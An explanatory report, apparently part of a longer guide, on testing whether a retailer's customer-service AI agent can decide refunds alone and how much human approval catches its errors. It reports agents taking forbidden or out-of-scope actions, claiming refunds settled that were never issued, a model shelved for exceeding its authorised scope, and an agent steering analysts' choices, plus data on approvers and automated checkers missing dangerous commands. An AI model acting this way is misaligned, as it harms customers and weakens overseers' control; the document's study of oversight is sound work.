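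People who trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before, or expected to save money wanted more automation. These are associations, so they don't show that offering customers a discount would make them want more automation. Concern about privacy made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues took the other factors into account.

The study asked about tasks an agent would do for its user, such as booking a trip. The retailer's agent works for the retailer, which gains when the agent refuses a refund, so people might well want more human involvement in its decisions than in those of an agent working for them. With 289 respondents and five tasks in each area, only about 58 people judged each task, so the study is more useful for comparing areas than for deciding about a particular action.

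Avaya also found that 37% of respondents would let an AI act on its own only if they could easily reverse the action. This fits the retailer's approach of rating each decision by whether someone can undo it. But customers may not know which actions are easy to undo. In the same survey, they were almost as willing to let an AI update their contact information as start a refund. If the retailer relied on their consent alone, it would let the AI change e-mail addresses about as readily as start refunds, and a thief can take over an account with one such change.

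## Testing whether the agent is reliable enough to decide alone

Even if the law lets the retailer's agent pay small refunds alone and customers would accept it, the retailer doesn't yet know how often the agent would pay the wrong ones. Reading a few conversations won't reveal the error rate, because an agent can write a polite message about a refund it never issued, or issue the same refund twice.

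### What a test should check

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a test run in which an agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent's reply was acceptable, and it had called the right tools in the right order. The error was visible only in the customer's loyalty points balance, which was 310 instead of 155.

The benchmark comes from Salesforce, which sells such agents. It has 555 tasks from nine areas of business. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check the designers set for that task. The checks can cover which tools the agent called, with what values and in what order, what it told the customer, which records it changed, and whether it did anything forbidden. When Banerjee and colleagues graded four systems on their replies alone, the success rates were 10.5 to 11 percentage points too high.

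The retailer should therefore check its records as well as the chat. It should also check how the agent reached the result. For example, an agent might refund the right order but open a stranger's order while looking for it.

The test has to repeat cases, because a single success doesn't show that the agent would handle the same request correctly again. It also needs cases that the agent should not finish because it lacks permission or a necessary fact. Without them, an agent that never stops to ask can get an excellent score.

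### Customers played by a language model

τ-bench, the test with the simulated retailer and the $54.04 water bottle, gives the model that plays the customer a hidden instruction. In the bottle case, the customer also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

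Returning the bottle and leaving the other items alone is the only outcome that fits both the simulated customer's wishes and the policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the whole database with this outcome and searches the agent's messages for two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent fails if any record differs or either amount is missing. The agent can word its messages however it likes, and the customer's wording changes each time, but nobody has to judge whether the conversation went well.

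This works only if the test's expected outcomes are correct. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of a university leaderboard for agents, keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 had faults. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and others had the wrong passenger details. Some tasks referred to dates that had already passed. An agent that followed the policy could fail these faulty tasks.

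Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, corrected many of these faults in March 2026. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, some tasks still have no solution or more than one right answer. The retailer will make similar mistakes when it writes its own tests, so it should look at each failed case before blaming the agent.

Sierra has also made the test harder. In 2025 it added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own, so the agent has to talk them through fixing their phones. In 2026 it added spoken conversations and a bank.

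### What current agents achieve

In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The best models now routinely exceed 80% on the retail, airline and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026).

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test, set in a bank. The agent has to search 698 documents for the policy instead of being given it at the start, and an average task requires about 19 of them and nearly ten tool calls. It learns of some of its tools only by reading about them in these documents. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but because of the rules for that card and her recent transactions, the agent must cancel it instead.

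When Sierra released the banking test in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the documents they needed, the best completed only about 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, later ran the test itself. Its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The two companies ran their tests separately, so the higher score may not be entirely due to better models.

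Customer support was also the hardest of the nine areas in the Salesforce benchmark. The sixteen systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6% across all tasks but averaged only 56% on customer support. The best system in that area, Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 68% but ranked twelfth overall, so a retailer that picked its model from the overall ranking would have missed it.

Test scores also depend on whether partly finished work earns credit. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis tested models on 657 workflows from finance, sales, support and other departments. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with credit for partly completed workflows, but it completed only 41.6% in full without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%. Customers are unlikely to see partly finished work as a partial success if, for example, the agent registers a return but doesn't issue the refund.

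Agents do worse on the phone than in text. By April 2026 the best voice agent completed 67% of τ-bench's tasks, up from 30% eight months earlier, while the best text agents completed about 85%, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*. Voice agents often misheard a letter in a name or e-mail address, so they could not identify the caller and failed at everything that followed. A company with a phone line therefore has to test its voice agent separately.

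A failed task isn't necessarily a harmful action, so a failure rate of 20% or 50% doesn't necessarily rule out giving an agent the final decision. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on long business tasks, Claude Opus 5 fully succeeded in 64% of its runs and broke a rule about procedure or protected records in only two of 50. In about a third of the runs, it followed these rules but didn't complete the task. At the retailer, such a failure might only take up an employee's time if the agent hands the case over. But if the agent tells the customer that everything is settled, she may never get her money.

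In the Salesforce results, agents did something forbidden in 8.8% of runs on tasks with explicit prohibitions. This includes attempts that the tool rejected, so a company whose tools enforce its rules would have fewer completed violations. The retailer should record separately whether a failed run paid a wrong refund, refused a valid one, tried something its tools blocked, or only left work for an employee.

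### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row if its attempts are independent. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of the retail tasks.

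To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 50%. The tester then averages these estimates over all tasks.

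Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense if they can test ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but not for a retailer's refunds, where each attempt affects a real customer.

Repeated attempts also show whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks. The last column below shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard and all attempts were independent.

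| Test and model | Success per attempt | Success in all attempts | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank in τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four attempts) | 2.0% |
| *BizAgentBench*, GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (three attempts) | 23.0% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (three attempts) | 62.6% |

All three models succeeded repeatedly far more often than predicted in the last column, because they kept succeeding at some tasks and failing at others. This pattern is useful to the retailer because if its agent nearly always mishandles gift returns but rarely anything else, it can send gift returns to an employee. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the retailer couldn't tell which cases to reassign.

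Most customers ask for a refund once, so the retailer's average loss depends on the agent's success rate per attempt, and an agent with a low pass^k can still make few mistakes in use. But the retailer also wants two customers with the same claim to get the same answer, and it doesn't want a customer to get an invalid claim approved by asking again.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are whether an agent copes with small changes, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"; whether its confidence predicts its success; and how serious its violations are. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

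A company might tell its agent to escalate any case it is unsure about, but this works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Princeton HAL tested this for 13 agents on the 26 airline tasks it had kept. It paired each agent's successes with its failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident in the success. Guessing would score 50%. The most accurate agent scored 68%, the highest score was 75%, and five agents scored below 50%. With so few tasks these figures are rough, but they suggest that an agent would be confident in many of its wrong refunds. The retailer would do better to base escalation on facts in its records, such as the amount of the refund or the number of recent claims.

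### Knowing when to stop

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this ability directly with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. In each, a user has given an instruction and the model considers one proposed action. It can act, ask the user for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. At the retailer, the agent would be asking for permission if it asked an employee to approve a $200 refund, and requesting a missing fact if it asked the customer which of her two orders she meant.

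Three computer science students independently labelled every scenario. At least two agreed on 149 scenarios, and their majority labels serve as the reference answers. The students wanted the agent to act in 69 scenarios, ask permission in 71, request a fact in eight and refuse in one. Because only one scenario calls for refusal, the test shows very little about whether an agent refuses when it should, though it shows much about whether it asks permission.

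Pochampally tested ten models, five of which appear below. A model can err by acting when the students would have stopped or by stopping when they would have acted.

| Model | Acted when most students would not | Did not act when most students would |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
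| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed much more in how often they went too far than in how often they held back. But some of these "errors" are reasonable disagreements. Each student chose the same label as the other two in only 74% to 80% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority in 73%.

An agent can also score well with a bad method. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looks for risky words and for phrases that suggest missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the test also contains 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one important respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The rule changed its decision in only nine of these pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in 46% to 71%. The retailer can write similar pairs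 for its own agent, such as the same return requested one day before and one day after the deadline, or the same change of address for a $60 parcel and a $1,500 laptop.

All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the work themselves. When Pochampally showed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a proposed action, it chose to ask permission in 47.5% of cases. When it had to carry out the same tasks with tools, it stopped to ask the user something in only 4.2%. The second setting also hid the proposed action and didn't mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an agent with a refund tool will handle a doubtful refund the way it said it would.

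Explicit rules helped a great deal. When a written policy determined the answer, three of the models made the right choice in 97% to 100% of cases, and they made no mistakes in 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's retailer. But in the Salesforce benchmark, agents fully succeeded in only 67% of runs on tasks with explicit prohibitions. They probably did worse because they had to find the facts and finish the task over a whole conversation, while Pochampally gave the models the rule and the facts and asked for one decision. A written rule such as "ask an employee before any refund above $50" is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace testing complete conversations.

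The newest models can still go beyond what they are allowed to do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Testing on the company's own cases

Public tests help a retailer choose which models to try, but they don't include its own products, policy or customers. The retailer can test its agent on these in *observe mode*, in which the agent records what it would have decided while people still make the decisions.

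Suppose a customer asks for a refund. A clerk handles the conversation as usual. The agent reads the same messages and order records, and writes a call to the refund tool. The retailer's software stores the call without running it. The clerk doesn't see the agent's proposal, because it might influence her, and the agent doesn't see her decision.

A senior employee then reviews every case in which the agent and the clerk disagreed, without knowing which decision was the agent's. She should also check a random sample of the cases in which they agreed, since both may have misread the same rule. The retailer can't assume the clerks' decisions are correct. Even the airline tasks in τ-bench had wrong answer keys, and the benchmark's designers presumably had more time than a clerk with a queue of customers.

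Observe mode doesn't test whether the agent asks the right questions, because the clerk asks them. If she asks for a photograph of a broken vase and the agent then makes the right decision, the retailer still doesn't know whether the agent would have asked for it. The agent also never sees the result of its own tool call, so the retailer can't see how it would handle an error message. To test both, the retailer can connect the agent to a copy of its database and let simulated customers or its own employees talk to it. A few of the employees should try to cheat the agent, like the journalists who emptied Claudius's shop.

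### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 300 refund cases. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If it made mistakes in 1% of cases, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting all 300 right, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%.

An agent with error rate p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So a company that sees no errors in n cases can use 3/n as an approximate upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence.

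The table shows what this means for a retailer that handles 300 refunds a day and pays 60 cents for an employee to check one.

| Cases without an error | Error rate is probably below | Time to collect the cases | Cost of checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 day | $180 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 days | $1,800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 days | $18,000 |

A day of checking takes little work and is enough to rule out a very bad agent. The retailer would need more than three months to show that errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000, and by then it may have changed the agent's model. The error rate it can tolerate depends on how much harm each mistake does.

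Errors in the test raise the upper bound on the true error rate, to about 1.6% with one error in 300 cases and about 2.1% with two. Claude Opus 5's two violations in 50 runs of *BizAgentBench* are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 12%.

The retailer also can't keep rewriting the agent's instructions until the agent passes the same 300 cases. The new instructions may work on those cases and fail on others, so the retailer needs new cases after each change. Repeating one simulated conversation 300 times doesn't count as testing 300 cases either.

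The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If just 15 of the 300 refunds were for broken goods and the agent handled all 15 correctly, it might still be wrong on up to about 20% of such refunds. An overall result can hide this because easy cases usually outnumber hard ones.

For the same reason, the bound no longer holds once something important changes. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, the agent may continue to apply the old limit. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the retailer is in effect using a different agent from the one it tested. Customers can change too, for example when they start using their own AI agents to write claims. The retailer therefore has to retest its agent after release.

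Dishonest customers make an agent's reliability harder to measure, because their cases aren't a random sample. Someone who wants a false refund will try different stories until one works and then use it again. An agent could get 30,000 ordinary cases right and still approve the refund every time it hears that story. For decisions that attract thieves, the retailer should have people search for weaknesses and count how many they find, rather than rely on a bound on the error rate calculated from honest customers' cases.

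### Comparing the agent with the employees

The retailer still has to decide what to compare the agent's error rate with. Clerks also make mistakes. If they are wrong more often than the agent, a manager who waits until the agent makes no mistakes before letting it decide gives customers worse decisions.

Observe mode measures both. Suppose the agent and the clerks handle the same 1,000 refund requests and agree on 940. The senior employee reviews the other 60 and finds the agent wrong in 25 and the clerks wrong in 35. She also checks 200 of the 940 agreed decisions and finds two wrong, which suggests that about nine of the 940 are wrong.

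| | Wrong when they disagreed | Both wrong (estimate) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 25 | 9 | 3.4% |
| Clerks | 35 | 9 | 4.4% |

The agent looks slightly better, but a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were equally accurate. The retailer can't yet claim that the agent makes fewer mistakes, though it has good evidence that the agent isn't much worse.

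This comparison would be much harder to make from old complaints, which mostly leave out wrongly granted refunds. The clerks would look more accurate than they are, and the agent's decisions would face a stricter check than theirs.

Similar error rates can also lead to different losses. The clerks' 44 mistakes may be small refunds to persistent customers, while the agent's 34 may be refusals of valid claims. If the agent's mistakes share one cause, such as a misread rule about gifts, the retailer could prevent many of them with a single correction, whereas it would have to retrain several clerks to get the same improvement.

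Comparing the agent with clerks on ordinary requests to change an e-mail address may not show which is better at stopping thieves. Thieves are rare, so a thousand requests might not include one, and both the agent and the clerks could appear perfect. The retailer would have to ask some employees to pose as thieves and try to take over test accounts, half by writing to the agent and half by writing to clerks who don't know about the test.

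## How much human approval prevents

The retailer can now estimate how often its agent and its clerks make mistakes when each decides separately. Under prior approval, a clerk reviews the agent's decisions, so the number of wrong refunds that go out also depends on her *catch rate*, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. Approval is a strong safeguard if she stops nine in ten, but if she stops one in ten, the retailer is paying 60 cents per refund for a review that delays refunds and prevents few mistakes.

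A clerk who handles refunds well herself may still miss many of the agent's mistakes, because she can approve its finished proposal without looking up the order. When she handles a refund herself, she has to look up the order before she can answer the customer.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a manager can overrule any proposal from a subordinate, but she needs information to do so sensibly, and getting it takes effort. If she knows too little to find a better option and believes that the subordinate mostly wants what she wants, her best choice is to accept his proposal, which gives him real authority even though she keeps the formal authority. Aghion and Tirole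 list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate.

The employee who approves the retailer's refunds may face both. She reviews 300 refunds a day, each with a customer waiting. If her screen shows only "Refund $38, damaged item, policy met", the agent has done all the investigating. She can reject the refund, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. She is an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, but in practice she does little more than an observer. The EU's Court of Justice was concerned with the same gap between formal role and actual practice in the case about SCHUFA's credit scores.

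The theory explains why a conscientious person might approve a wrong proposal, but not how often this happens. Anthropic published two trials in 2026 that give some numbers.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of Claude Code. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an *automated checker*, a separate model or rule that allows or blocks each action before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a trial that compares the checker with people.

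A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and had them work with an AI agent in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

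The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of this table follows from these totals and Anthropic's count of the commands that only one of them stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

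The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so having them review just those commands would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company can't assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first missed, because some mistakes may be hard for both to recognise.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than changes in their attention. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to have passed 50 requests by then.

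An employee who approves one refund a minute reaches her fiftieth in under an hour. If the retailer's agent is wrong in 3.4% of cases, as in the earlier example, about ten of its 300 daily refunds are wrong. If she caught errors at the testers' average rate, she would stop one or two of them a day. If she caught 5% of them, she would stop one every other day.

These rates may not apply directly to refunds. Approving refunds is part of the employee's job, and her manager may ask about her mistakes, whereas the testers had no stake in the system. A refund is also easier to understand than a programming command. But anyone who read the commands carefully could see they were dangerous, while a wrong refund can look exactly like a right one. The trial is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger most of the time when they approve a long series of requests, but it doesn't show what the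 retailer's own employees would catch.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it makes the checker and published the trial to defend a change to its product. It doesn't say how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the trial, which makes the 89% hard to judge, because a checker that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, but not how many of these blocks were justified.

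Willison (2026) is a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepts that a checker is better than asking people to confirm actions all day. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, so he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its trial. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

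Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on three subscription plans, although it notes that the safety data covers only Claude Code.

### What an approval rate can't tell

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking by reflex, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of the requests, since most are probably for safe, routine commands.

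Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 34 are wrong, and an employee rejects 30. If all 30 are wrong, she has caught 88% of the errors. If she picked the 30 at random, she has probably caught about one. Her approval rate is 97% either way, so a manager who sees only that number can't tell whether she reviewed the refunds carefully.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. They may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often than permission requests and describe the work in terms of what the users wanted. The rejections suggest that people engage with a proposal when they can see what else the agent could do, although a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found an error.

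Many users have also set the agent to ask less often. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off its permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with the checks off. The retailer's employee may not be able to switch off her approval step, but if her queue grows long enough, she can select every refund on the page and approve them all at once.

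### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A refund is often either right or wrong under the retailer's policy. Other decisions, such as how much store credit to offer a customer whose parcel arrived a week late, have several defensible answers. An approver may have no error to catch in these cases, but it still matters whether she or the agent makes the choice.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who makes such choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026). In their trial, 50 analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data each worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They evaluated an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that in this kind of work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while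 the expert makes the decisions that matter.

The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The shares in the table come from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial.

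| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Harvest per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them, or compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those in the programme | 81% |

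On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. A coin flip determined which option was the agent's, so agreement between the analysts and their agents on the better method can't explain the difference.

One reason is that the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst took a position. It did so in 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, so many analysts probably had no opinion before the agent stated its preference.

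Forming an opinion first only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. They switched sides in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other side, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. The difference shows that the agent, rather than second thoughts alone, caused most of the reversals.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when their agent favoured this, and 36% when it favoured the opposite. By then they had a numerical result and a threshold that the programme had to meet, so they did not have to rely on the agent's opinion alone. The effect is statistically uncertain. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that it is statistically significant at the usual level in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis (p = 0.069), even though both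 tests looked for an effect in only one direction.

Even so, the analysts may not have controlled the outcome. The agent's four assigned preferences on method predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. If the agent chooses which farms to count and how to count them, its choices can determine the conclusion even when the analyst applies the threshold faithfully. In the same way, an agent that classifies a vase as "damaged in transit" has nearly decided the refund before an employee checks the claim against the policy.

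Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI misses much of its influence. The retailer therefore can't ask its approvers whether they think for themselves and trust the answer.

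Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, because both options were defensible and someone with no strong view can reasonably accept a sound argument. The trial measures who had real authority over the analysis, but it doesn't measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes. It involved only one task, with artificial data from a field that was new to the analysts, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their study plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, they told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent may argue less firmly.

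However, an agent given no instruction to take a side also favored particular options, making the same choices on all four methods and the recommendation in 91% of runs. If 50 clerks consult the same agent about store credit, customers may get more consistent treatment, but the retailer shouldn't treat the clerks' agreement as 50 separate judgements.

The 50 analysts who had an agent also worked faster, taking a median of 65 minutes compared with 90 for the eleven participants who chose to work without one. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the eleven. The eleven were less experienced on average, so the agent may not account for all of the difference.

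### Whether a person improves on the agent

Psychologists studied the same problem long before language models and called it *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), people performed a simulated flying task with an aid that was usually right. They missed events the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

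Giving reviewers a stake may not solve this. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments on 3,132 people, which Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi published in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI, they said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The retailer's approvers might care more about their jobs than these participants did about a bonus, but the result still weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers failed only because they had nothing to lose.

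In other experiments, people do much better with an agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security staff sort e-mails reported as possible fraud. This work is closer to customer service than programming is, because the staff work through a queue and judge each case. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% and found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute. The agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations both made them more efficient.

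Bono's comparison is with analysts who had no agent, but a company deciding whether to keep an approver has to know whether a person with an agent does better than the agent alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

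The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems were far weaker than current agents. The results are averages over very different tasks, and none shows what a particular retailer would find. But the simple explanation for the pattern is that someone who is worse than the AI at a task is often also bad at recognising which of its answers to overrule.

An approver can do harm by rejecting correct proposals. Of the agent's 1,000 refund decisions, 34 are wrong and 966 are right. If she catches 13.6% of the wrong ones, she corrects between four and five. If she also overrules 0.5% of the right ones, she introduces about five new errors, and the retailer is no better off. If she catches 60% of the wrong ones, she corrects about 20, and the benefit disappears only if she overrules about 2% of the right ones. As the agent improves, she has fewer errors to correct, so a lower rate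 of wrongful rejections is enough to cancel the benefit.

### When review is worth having

None of these experiments had employees approve refunds or account changes, so the retailer has to infer from other kinds of work what its approvers need. The most obvious lesson is to give them few cases. An employee with five hours a day for approvals can spend one minute on each of 300 refunds. If the retailer sends her only the 20 riskiest decisions, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

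If the retailer uses facts in its records to choose which cases an employee must approve, as it should for escalation, her queue will also contain a larger share of wrong proposals. She has a reason to keep looking if she finds something wrong in every tenth case, but if she finds nothing for a week, she will probably start approving proposals without checking them.

Time helps the person approving an action only if she has evidence to examine. From the conversation alone, neither she nor a later auditor can recognise a thief who is changing a customer's e-mail address, but she can stop the change if she also sees that he failed to enter a code sent to the phone number on the account. For a refund, she should see the order date, the warehouse scan, the customer's photograph and the relevant rule, rather than the agent's statement that the refund meets the policy.

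The evidence on the agent's explanations is mixed. They helped Bono's analysts, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial later repeated the agent's arguments as their own. The retailer could show the records first and the agent's reasoning only when the employee asks for it. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that an agent should make the best case for each option. An approver might then read that the vase probably broke in transit, but also that the customer has claimed for three broken vases since June.

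She also needs real alternatives to approval. The screen could let her pay part of the amount, send a replacement, ask for another photograph or refuse. Choosing one of these must not count against her. If approving takes five seconds but rejecting means handling a ten-minute conversation herself, and her manager measures how many cases she closes, the retailer is giving her an incentive to approve.

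For the most serious decisions, the retailer can ask the employee to record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues also propose this but didn't test it. In their trial, analysts changed 60% of their stated choices when the agent disagreed. The retailer's software should therefore save the employee's first answer and send any disagreement to a second person, instead of letting her change her answer to match the agent's.

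In the earlier example of observe mode, the agent was right in 35 of its 60 disagreements with the clerks. If a senior employee settled every disagreement correctly, only the nine or so errors that the agent and the clerks shared would remain, compared with 34 for the agent alone. She would have to settle more than 35 correctly to improve on the agent. This arrangement doesn't save the clerks any time, because they still work through every case as if the agent didn't exist, so it makes sense only for decisions that are both rare and expensive to get wrong.

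### Measuring the approvers

The retailer can measure its own catch rate by copying the design of Anthropic's August trial. It mixes wrong proposals in with the real ones and records whether employees approve them, while the software blocks the wrong ones from taking effect. The wrong proposals should resemble mistakes the agent made in observe mode, such as accepting a return two days after the deadline. An obvious error, such as a $9,000 refund for a water bottle, would show only whether employees were paying attention at all.

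Suppose the retailer plants 50 such proposals over a month and its employees stop 30. Their catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The retailer should also check a sample of their rejections to find out how often they overrule the agent when it is right. It should tell employees that it runs these tests. That may make them more careful, which helps as long as the tests continue. If the retailer stops after a month, employees may become less careful, and the measured catch rate would then be too high.

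The retailer should break down the results by type of decision and by how many cases the employee had already reviewed that day. If she stops 70% of wrong refunds in her first hour and 20% in her fourth, the retailer can shorten her review shifts before concluding that approval doesn't work.

Overestimating the catch rate can be worse than having no approver. A manager who believes that someone checks every refund may feel safe raising the tool's limit from $50 to $500. If the approver stops only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the retailer loses an average of $432 on each wrong $500 refund. Under the old limit, it could lose at most $50 on a refund, even with no approver. The retailer should therefore use its measured catch rate when calculating which decisions to leave to the agent.

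## Calculating which decisions to leave to the agent

The retailer has measured its agent's error rate in observe mode and its approvers' catch rate by planting wrong proposals. With those two rates, the loss from a wrong refund and the cost of a review, it can calculate when approval saves more than it costs. The numbers in its calculation are invented, except for the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from the testers in Anthropic's August trial.

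### The agent alone or with approval

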